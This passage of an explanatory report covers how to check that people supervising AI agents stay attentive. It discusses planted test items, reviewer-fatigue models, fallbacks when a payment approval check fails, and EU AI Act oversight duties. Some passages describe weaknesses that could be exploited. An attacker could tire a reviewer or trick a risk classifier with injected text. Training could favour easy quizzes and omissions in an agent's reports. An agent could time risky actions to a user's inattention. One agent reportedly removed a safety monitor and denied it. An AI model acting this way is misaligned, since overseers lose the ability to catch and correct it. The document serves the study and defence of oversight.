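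Using odds makes it easier to update the estimate after each further test. Inattentive users miss 80 percent of items and attentive users miss 10 percent, so each miss multiplies the odds of inattention by eight. The odds start at 1 to 9. One miss raises them to 8 to 9, and a second raises them to 64 to 9, which is an 88 percent probability of inattention. If the user catches the second item instead, the probability falls to 16 percent. So after one miss, the agent should show the user another planted item before it does anything drastic.

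The second miss counts this much only if it is independent of the first. A developer who doesn't know that a certain command overwrites a project's history will miss it twice for the same reason, so the second miss is no further evidence about her attention. If the agent tells her about the first miss, she will probably look harder for a while, so catching the second item is weaker evidence of how she normally reviews.

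The catch rates in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands were far lower, about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If those rates stand for attentive and inattentive users, they miss 83 and 95 percent of items respectively, so one miss multiplies the odds of inattention by only 1.14 and raises its probability from 10 percent to 11. About 16 misses in a row would provide as much evidence as one miss in the first case. If the agent shows 20 prompts an hour and plants items in 3 percent of them, the user would see 16 planted items in about 27 hours of work.

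A check needs items that a competent, attentive user would almost always catch. Designers could test each item on rested experts first and discard any that the experts miss. An item can also be too easy, because one that even a distracted user would notice doesn't show whether the user is paying attention. But items that are too hard do more damage, because a system that uses them will mostly penalise people for missing things that few people would spot.

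### When more questions make supervision worse

Planted items, quizzes and approval prompts all use up the attention they are supposed to protect. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who tires as requests add up. A guard, which is software that scores the risk of each action, either lets the action run or sends it to her. Her reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action sent to her, is

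r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests she has handled and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she is perfect up to the 25th request and then loses two percentage points with each one. The developer moving the online shop would stop the deletion at prompt 47 with a probability of 56 percent. From prompt 65 onwards she would stop only one dangerous action in five.

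Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan personally labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or the reviewer misses it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
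|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than letting some run without review. But the exact settings shouldn't guide product design. Two-thirds of the actions Turan used were dangerous, so the best guard had to send the reviewer about two-thirds of them, whereas nearly all of a real coding agent's commands are harmless. Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Under that curve, the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, although a half-hour break fully restored Mackworth's watchers.

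The result depends on one assumption in particular, that fatigue lowers her scrutiny of the dangerous actions themselves. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, ten of them dangerous. A guard can pick out 30 that look risky, and these include eight of the ten. Turan's formula with a capacity of 25 gives these averages if the dangerous commands are evenly spread within each group:

| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous commands she stops, out of ten |
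|---|---|
| Only the 30 risky-looking commands | 7.9 |
| All 100 in mixed order | 5.6 |
| The 30 risky-looking commands, then the other 70 | 8.7 |

In the mixed order, harmless prompts wear her out before she reaches many of the dangerous ones. If the extra 70 come last, she is just as tired by the end, but her fatigue affects only commands she would otherwise never have seen, and even careless review of those adds something. In this model, extra requests do harm only when they come before the ones that matter.

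Agents usually can't put the risky commands first, because the task determines the order. The shop's agent has to create the new table before it can delete the old one. An agent that collects its proposals for a single review could sort them by risk without adding to the user's work.

Anthropic's experiment gives the assumption some support, because the catch rate for the dangerous command itself fell during a session. It also suggests that limiting the number of prompts achieves little if the reviewer is poor to begin with. If she catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in her first 50 prompts and 5 percent afterwards, she stops 1.4 of the ten when she sees only the risky-looking prompts and 1.1 when she sees all 100, so more than eight run either way.

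An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a guard that sent 88 percent of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one got past the reviewer 40 percent of the time. With a guard that sent 26 percent, the reviewer did not tire until about 100 harmless actions. But a guard that sends fewer actions to the reviewer is also more likely to let the malicious one run without review.

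Supervising several agents has a similar effect without any attacker. If each agent sends 20 prompts an hour, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 prompts reaches that limit in 75 minutes with one agent and 15 minutes with five. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

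### What an interruption costs

Companies that build agents treat unnecessary questions as a fault. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models in training, lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the ways to be annoying and less useful. *Set Human Oversight*, HiveMQ's guide to configuring agents that work with factory data, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) also warn against constant requests for approval. None of the three measures the harm an interruption does.

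VibeCheck's required explanations added about 16 minutes to participants' first task, but the experiment did not measure how long a developer takes to resume other work after an agent's question. Resuming that work could easily take longer than answering the question.

A rough calculation can still show where a question is worth asking. The average time a question saves is the share of commands that are dangerous, multiplied by how much the question raises her chance of stopping a dangerous one, multiplied by the time it would take to repair the damage. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a question raises her chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points, and repairs take two working days (960 minutes), then each question saves an average of 0.002 × 0.2 × 960 minutes, or about 23 seconds. If answering it and getting back to work takes a minute, asking about every command wastes her time.

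If the agent instead asks only about commands that delete data, and one in 20 of those is dangerous, the same question saves almost ten minutes on average. The 20-point gain is the least certain number here, because there is so little evidence on how many errors such questions catch. But even a gain of three points would justify spending a minute on each question about deletions, while asking about every command would require a gain of 52 points.

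### Fixed, random and risk-triggered checks

The simplest schedule is a check at fixed intervals, but users can learn its rhythm, as Shackel did with Mackworth's clock, and answer without thinking. Fixed intervals work better when knowing the timing in advance does no harm. For example, a pilot who knows the month of her proficiency check can prepare for it only by practising. Fixed intervals also suit standing permissions, which let an agent repeat a kind of action without asking. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, an Amazon Web Services guide, recommends that users reconfirm the riskier permissions at set intervals or not grant them.

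Random checks, such as the planted threats in airport luggage, are harder to anticipate and give a fairer sample of how someone normally reviews. However, they are slow to reveal inattention, and a user could approve the deletion of the customer table long before they do. If the agent plants items in 3 percent of prompts and an inattentive user misses 80 percent of them, her first miss comes after about 42 prompts on average, or two hours.

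A risk-triggered check runs before the agent does something that could cause serious harm. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the user. They point out that a checkpoint after a payment comes too late for meaningful consent. AWS similarly advises letting agents read data freely, but requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

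This schedule works only as well as the agent estimates risk. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. In an example from HiveMQ's guide, the agent asks for feedback only if its confidence is below 0.85, so it wouldn't ask about a mistake it was confident in. An attacker may also be able to lower the estimate, since text in a web page or email could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. AWS therefore recommends using fixed rules to set the final risk level.

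If the agent asks questions only before risky actions, the user can also come to assume that everything else is safe. A developer who gets a question before every deletion may stop reading the commands that come without one. Randomly planted items partly address this because they can appear among the ordinary prompts.

Neither AWS nor HiveMQ reports comparing the three schedules, so any recommendation has to rest on what each schedule can do. Only risk-triggered questions can protect a particular command, and random planted items are the best way to find out whether the user is reading at all. A sensible agent would ask about every irreversible action, plant an occasional item elsewhere, and plant another soon after a miss. It would also count all of these checks against the user's capacity.

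### One failed check on a payment agent

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. An agent pays invoices automatically but asks the user first if the bank details have changed.

Suppose the online shop has an agent like this. An invoice for €18,000 arrives from its packaging supplier with a new account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or the invoice may be fraudulent. The agent asks the shop's bookkeeper to approve the payment and to say what has changed since last month's invoice. She approves it and answers "the amount". The amount is the same as last month's, so she has failed the check.

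The agent could pause the payment, show her the two account numbers side by side and suggest that she call the supplier on the phone number on file. If the new account is genuine, the supplier gets its money late and the shop may owe a fee. If it isn't, the shop keeps €18,000. A late payment is much easier to put right than a stolen one, so pausing is a good first response. The agent should pause only this invoice, because holding every payment would give her a strong reason to turn the check off. The pause also has to give her some new information or a rest, and she shouldn't be able to pass the check just by trying the remaining answers until one works.

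Handing over means sending the decision to someone else, such as the finance manager. AWS recommends this when the first reviewer doesn't respond. If nobody else responds either, the agent should default to a safe option, typically blocking the action. AWS also advises storing the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences where the reviewer can read them. The manager should not see that the bookkeeper has approved the payment, since she might then skip checking it herself. Handing over takes more work than a pause and can fail in the same way, because a manager who receives six bookkeepers' failed checks may be more tired than any of them.

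The agent could instead restrict itself. It could keep paying regular suppliers at their known accounts, up to €500 each, but not pay a new account until the bookkeeper passes a later check. Most of her work would continue, and the possible loss would be small. Unlike a car's lockout, which usually removes all the automation, this restriction removes only the part that needs the most supervision. It should be brief after one failure, because in the first calculation over half of the people who missed an item were attentive, but two failures justify a longer restriction.

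The last possibility is to continue after a timeout. HiveMQ lets its customers choose whether an agent that gets no reply continues, skips the action for now or cancels it. By default, an agent waiting for feedback continues after five minutes, as if someone had approved. If the agent used that default and treated her failed answer as no answer, it would pay the €18,000 at 4:05 for a request made at 4:00. The check would only delay the payment. A wrong answer is a worse basis for payment than silence, because it shows that she hasn't understood what she is approving.

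HiveMQ suggests continuing only with actions that are acceptable to run without approval, and recommends cancelling high-impact ones. Continuing makes sense for recording a sensor reading overnight. Cancelling is not always safer, though. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the agent cancels the request and the line keeps making faulty goods. For each action, the designer has to compare the harm of doing it wrongly with the harm of not doing it, and choose the fallback before the agent starts work.

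When the bookkeeper fails the check, the agent's best response is to hold the invoice, restrict payments to new accounts, and then ask her once more with the account numbers in view. If she fails again, the agent should pass the decision to the manager. It can do all this without working out whether the invoice is fraudulent.

### Who should run the check

An agent that runs its own checks has a conflict of interest, even if nobody designed it to deceive. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation and validation that justify its action. They examined 63 public research papers and technical documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, but checkpoint placement was in only six and a validator independent of the agent in four. These figures show how little outsiders can verify, but they can't tell us how many agents have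 an independent checker, because the sample was chosen for its technical detail and companies may have controls they don't describe in public.

Training makes the conflict worse. Suppose a developer trains an agent to complete tasks, and a task counts as complete once the user passes a quiz that the agent wrote. The agent can ask a probing question, which 90 percent of careful users and 30 percent of careless users pass, or an easy one, which 98 and 96 percent pass. If 40 percent of users are careless, 66 percent of all users pass the probing question and 97 percent pass the easy one. Even if the agent doesn't intend to weaken the check or know that any users are careless, training will favour the easy question, which stops only one careless user in 25.

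The same pressure applies to how the agent reports its work. If tired users approve a summary more often when it leaves out an unfinished copy, training on their approvals rewards the omission. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. The strength of the effect will depend on how much of the training uses such approvals and what else it rewards. For example, an agent that also loses reward whenever an automatic test finds lost data has a reason to mention the copy.

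Turan proposes that the guard adjust its thresholds using the reviewer's record, including which actions she always approves and which she always blocks. But in Turan's own model, a reviewer who has handled 65 requests approves four out of five dangerous ones. A guard that learned from those approvals could treat the actions as routine and stop asking about them. Turan does want the system to re-evaluate new rules before using them. It would also help to leave out approvals from sessions in which the reviewer failed a check, and to give more weight to her refusals, which she is less likely to make by reflex.

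A separate system should therefore choose the planted items, write the questions, score the answers and apply the fallback. Its developer can judge the questions by whether people who pass them also catch planted errors, and should ignore the agent's completion rate when doing so. A different AI model can write the questions if fixed rules determine when to ask them. The system should tell the agent what it may no longer do, but not when its user is inattentive, because an agent with bad aims could save its riskiest actions for those moments.

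The agent also mustn't be able to remove the check. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI said in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Turan's own guard works only because the agent is configured to ask, which Turan calls "cooperative" oversight. A stronger design puts the guard between the agent and its tools, so every command to the database or the bank must pass through it. For the payment agent, the bank itself could refuse transfers to new accounts, whatever the agent sends it.

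### Whether a failed check may give the agent more freedom

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than people did. This supports only giving an AI model the power to block, and provides no evidence that an agent should act on its own judgement when its user's judgement fails. So it doesn't justify letting the agent decide what to do about the changed account number it has noticed, even if the bookkeeper is not paying attention.

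Both companies have told their models how much authority users have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should treat users like relatively trusted adult members of the public and operators, the businesses that deploy it, like relatively trusted employers. It asks Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more conservative. It also asks Claude to stop if Anthropic genuinely tells it to, even if Claude disagrees, because stopping is rarely harmful. Claude is asked not to undermine appropriate human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning.

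OpenAI's arrangement is similar. The company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out what the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. Mowshowitz adds that a model should report evidence of compromised oversight. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims.

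Neither set of aims supports giving the agent more freedom after a failed check. The agent is allowed to pay the €18,000 because the bookkeeper approved it. Her wrong answer makes that approval weaker evidence of what she wants, so the agent has less permission than before, and her authority does not pass to it. Telling the finance manager that the bookkeeper failed the check fits OpenAI's aim of exposing compromised oversight, but choosing an account for her would replace her judgement.

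Incentives are another reason to let failed checks only narrow what the agent may do, since the agent then gains nothing by causing them. If failed checks gave the agent more freedom, an agent trained to finish tasks would gain whenever its user failed, and training could favour confusing questions as well as bland ones. That rule would also take decisions away from many attentive users, because one failed check is weak evidence that a user can't supervise.

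Two cases look like exceptions. First, the bookkeeper may have told the agent in advance to pay known suppliers up to €500 when she is unavailable. The agent can keep paying them after a failed check because she gave that permission earlier, when she could think about it. Second, an action may be dangerous to abandon halfway. If the developer fails a check while the agent is copying her shop's customer records, the agent may need to finish the copy or undo it. The designer should specify such a safe state beforehand and allow only the steps that lead to it, which never include deleting the old table.

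A narrower agent can still override its user. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to voice a concern but then do as the user asks. A freelancer paying her own bills may answer a quiz carelessly because she has already phoned the supplier and knows the new account is genuine. If the agent added the check on its own initiative, it should show her the account number, ask again and then follow a clear instruction. The shop's bookkeeper has less authority because the money belongs to the shop. Her employer can require a second person to approve every new account, and an agent that enforces this rule is following the employer's decision about her authority, not making its own.

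## What European Union law requires and forbids

The shop decides who may approve its payments. European Union law will limit that freedom for some uses of AI by requiring companies to choose competent supervisors. The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Articles 14, 26 and 4 deal with the people who supervise or operate these systems.

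Article 14 applies to providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or has a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these purposes include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

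Article 26 requires deployers of the same systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operates the systems for them.

None of these duties applies to someone who uses an agent in her private life, because she is not a deployer. A coding agent is not high-risk when a developer uses it to move an online shop to a new database, so only Article 4 applies to her business. The same is true of most work people give to coding and browser agents. An agent that ranked job applicants would be high-risk, even if a person approved every decision. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft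 guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification.

### The duties in force in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, before the duties for high-risk systems had taken effect. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

| Provision | Who must comply | Systems | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | All | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
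| Article 5, ban on inferring emotions | Providers and deployers | Those used at work or in education | In force since February 2025 |
| Article 14, design for oversight | Providers | High-risk | Starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26, competent overseers | Deployers | High-risk | Same dates as Article 14 |

The EU's main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

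If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the starting date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Copies of the same model sold after that date are exempt too. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply in any case.

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they need only take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The EU explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. Article 4 is therefore hard to enforce against a company whose staff took a course, even if they learned nothing from it.

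### Competence with no date for a retest

None of the three articles requires anyone to test an overseer's competence, either at the start or later. An airline captain must pass a check every 12 months, but a loan officer who supervises an AI system could meet the requirements of Article 26 on her first day and never be tested.

The duty arguably continues anyway, because Article 26 requires overseers to "have" the necessary competence and Article 14 requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use. On this reading, a deployer whose overseer has lost her skills would be in breach. But without a test, neither the deployer nor a regulator would be likely to find out.

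A provider could make retesting compulsory. Article 14 lets it specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions call for a test every six months, the deployer has to arrange it. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a requirement, since customers may prefer a product without one.

In its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advises companies to evaluate what people have learned from their training. For an insulin pump that proposes doses, for example, it describes a continuous training and evaluation plan for doctors and technicians, with special attention whenever the system changes. Retesting at that point is sensible, because an overseer's knowledge of the old version may mislead her about the new one.

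Critics think the Act relies on abilities that it does little to secure. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth objects that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, or for how long. He overstates the point about skills, since Article 26 covers them, at least on paper. He is right about attention and time, since the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may review or for how long. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, which linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12 percent more mental fatigue.

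Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias on providers, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the context in which people use it. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and argue that it had enabled overseers to remain aware. Awareness may not help much either if overseers are like the watchers in vigilance experiments, who performed no better when researchers urged them to pay attention.

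Official guidance has not yet filled the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the duties to later guidelines. Before the amendment, the Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* advised that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. The *AI literacy workplace framework* from interface, a European think tank, argues that companies need a way to measure what staff know, and finds no published evidence that any literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires.

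The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, partly agrees with the critics. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on the flawed assumptions behind human oversight, it warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions can leave companies with duties that are unclear or lack detail. The warning is about regulation in general, but it fits Article 14 well.

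### What an employer may measure

A company that wants to check its overseers' attention must also respect limits on monitoring staff. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines count facial expressions, posture, body movements and typing patterns as biometric data, and extend the ban to inferring intentions.

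The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain. A camera that detects a train driver's drooping eyelids is therefore not an emotion recognition system. But Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the Commission reads the ban's safety exception narrowly, so software that looks for burnout or depression in employees is still illegal.

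Attention is harder to classify. Software that records only whether the overseer's eyes are on the screen doesn't infer an emotion. Software that concludes from her face that she is bored probably does, and software that predicts from her typing that she is about to approve something without reading it may be inferring an intention. A designer can avoid most of this risk by recording what the overseer does without inferring her state of mind.

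The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to measurements that fall outside the ban. An employer that logs review times or gaze needs a legal basis and a specific purpose. Consent is rarely a good basis, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The employer must tell staff about the monitoring, collect no more than the purpose requires and delete the data when it is no longer needed. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must assess the impact beforehand. EU countries can add stricter rules for workplaces.

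These conditions are easier to meet for review times than for gaze. An approval system usually already records when someone made a decision, and Article 26 will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. But using those logs to rank employees is a different purpose and needs its own justification. A camera collects much more data, and gaze is a poor indicator of who catches errors, so an employer would struggle to show that it needs the footage.

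### A bank that plants false recommendations

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to lend to individual customers. Each loan officer reviews 40 recommendations a day and can override any of them. The bank invents some applicants to check whether officers read the files. One has a steady income and no debts, but the system recommends refusal because of three missed payments that aren't in her file. If the officer accepts the recommendation, a message tells the officer it was a test, and the bank records the mistake.

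The loan system is high-risk because Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness. From December 2027 the bank must assign competent people to oversee it, unless the system is old enough to be exempt. Article 26 lets financial institutions meet the duty to monitor the system by following financial law on internal governance, but they must still choose competent overseers.

The Act neither requires nor forbids the planted recommendations. AESIA recommends a very similar "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people notice. But AESIA wants providers to use this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

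That caution makes sense for an insulin dose, since a doctor who missed the planted error could harm a patient. The loan applicant is invented, so no real person can be denied a loan because of the test. Restricting the test to a training room would also make it less informative, because an officer who knows she is being tested will read more carefully than usual. The bank's live test is therefore defensible if it uses only invented applicants and keeps them out of its real lending records, though it would still depart from AESIA's advice.

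The rules affect each possible record differently:

| What the bank records | Ban on inferring emotions | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that each officer misses | Does not apply | Justifiable if the bank explains the tests to staff and limits how it uses the results |
| Time spent on each file | Does not apply | Justifiable for checking workload, less so for ranking people |
| Where an officer's eyes point | Probably does not apply | Hard to justify |
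| Boredom or frustration, from her face or typing | Prohibited | Irrelevant, because the practice is already illegal |

The bank should tell officers that the tests exist, but it may keep their timing secret. If the bank used a second AI system to evaluate officers' performance, that system would also be high-risk, because Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers. From December 2027 the bank would have to inform the officers and their representatives before using it, and assign someone competent to oversee it.

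### Real oversight or someone to blame

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which supports the bank's tests. EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Unless a bank has shown its officers known errors, it can't tell whether they provide such oversight or merely click "accept", even if they have training certificates. Applicants have the most to lose, because a customer whom the system wrongly refuses depends on the officer to notice.

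The tests can also protect the officers. If nearly everyone misses planted errors after the thirtieth file of the day, the bank has evidence that 40 files a day is too many. Without the tests, it might learn this only after a scandal and blame the officer who signed the file.

Opponents can reply that the tests make it easier to blame the officer. EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation. The bank's log would list officers who had missed errors before. If the AI system wrongly refused a real customer, the bank could point to the officer's record and say little about the system that produced the recommendation or the managers who set her workload.

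Official guidance is inconsistent about whether responsibility falls on the people who oversee a system. The EDPS wants organisations not to misuse human oversight as a fallback for responsibility when a system fails. In explaining automation bias, AESIA places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system. Elsewhere in its guide, AESIA assigns responsibility to people at both the provider and the company using the system. It therefore probably doesn't mean to single out the loan officer, but a bank's lawyers could still quote the passage on automation bias against her.

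The tests can also turn into surveillance without any change to the software. The bank might introduce them to measure workload, then later use the scores in performance reviews. The GDPR restricts such reuse, but an employee has to know about it before she can object. Once scores affect pay, officers have a reason to override more recommendations in case they are planted errors. If most planted errors are wrongful refusals, officers will start approving loans that some customers can't repay.

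Individual scores would also be unfair for a long time. If 3 percent of the recommendations are planted, an officer sees about 25 planted ones a month. Based on the airport study by Buser and colleagues, a score from 25 would have a reliability of about 0.39, so most of the difference between two officers would be due to luck. Reliability would take nearly four months to reach 0.7, which is still too low for judging individuals.

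The tests are therefore worth running if the bank first uses the results to judge its own arrangements, such as workload, the display and the quality of the recommendations. It can offer an officer more training after repeated misses, but it should keep the scores out of disciplinary decisions. The AI Act doesn't require the bank to limit its use of the results in this way. The closest provision is Article 26, which requires the bank to give overseers the necessary support. An officer could cite it if the bank knew that 40 files a day were too many and responded only by recording her name.
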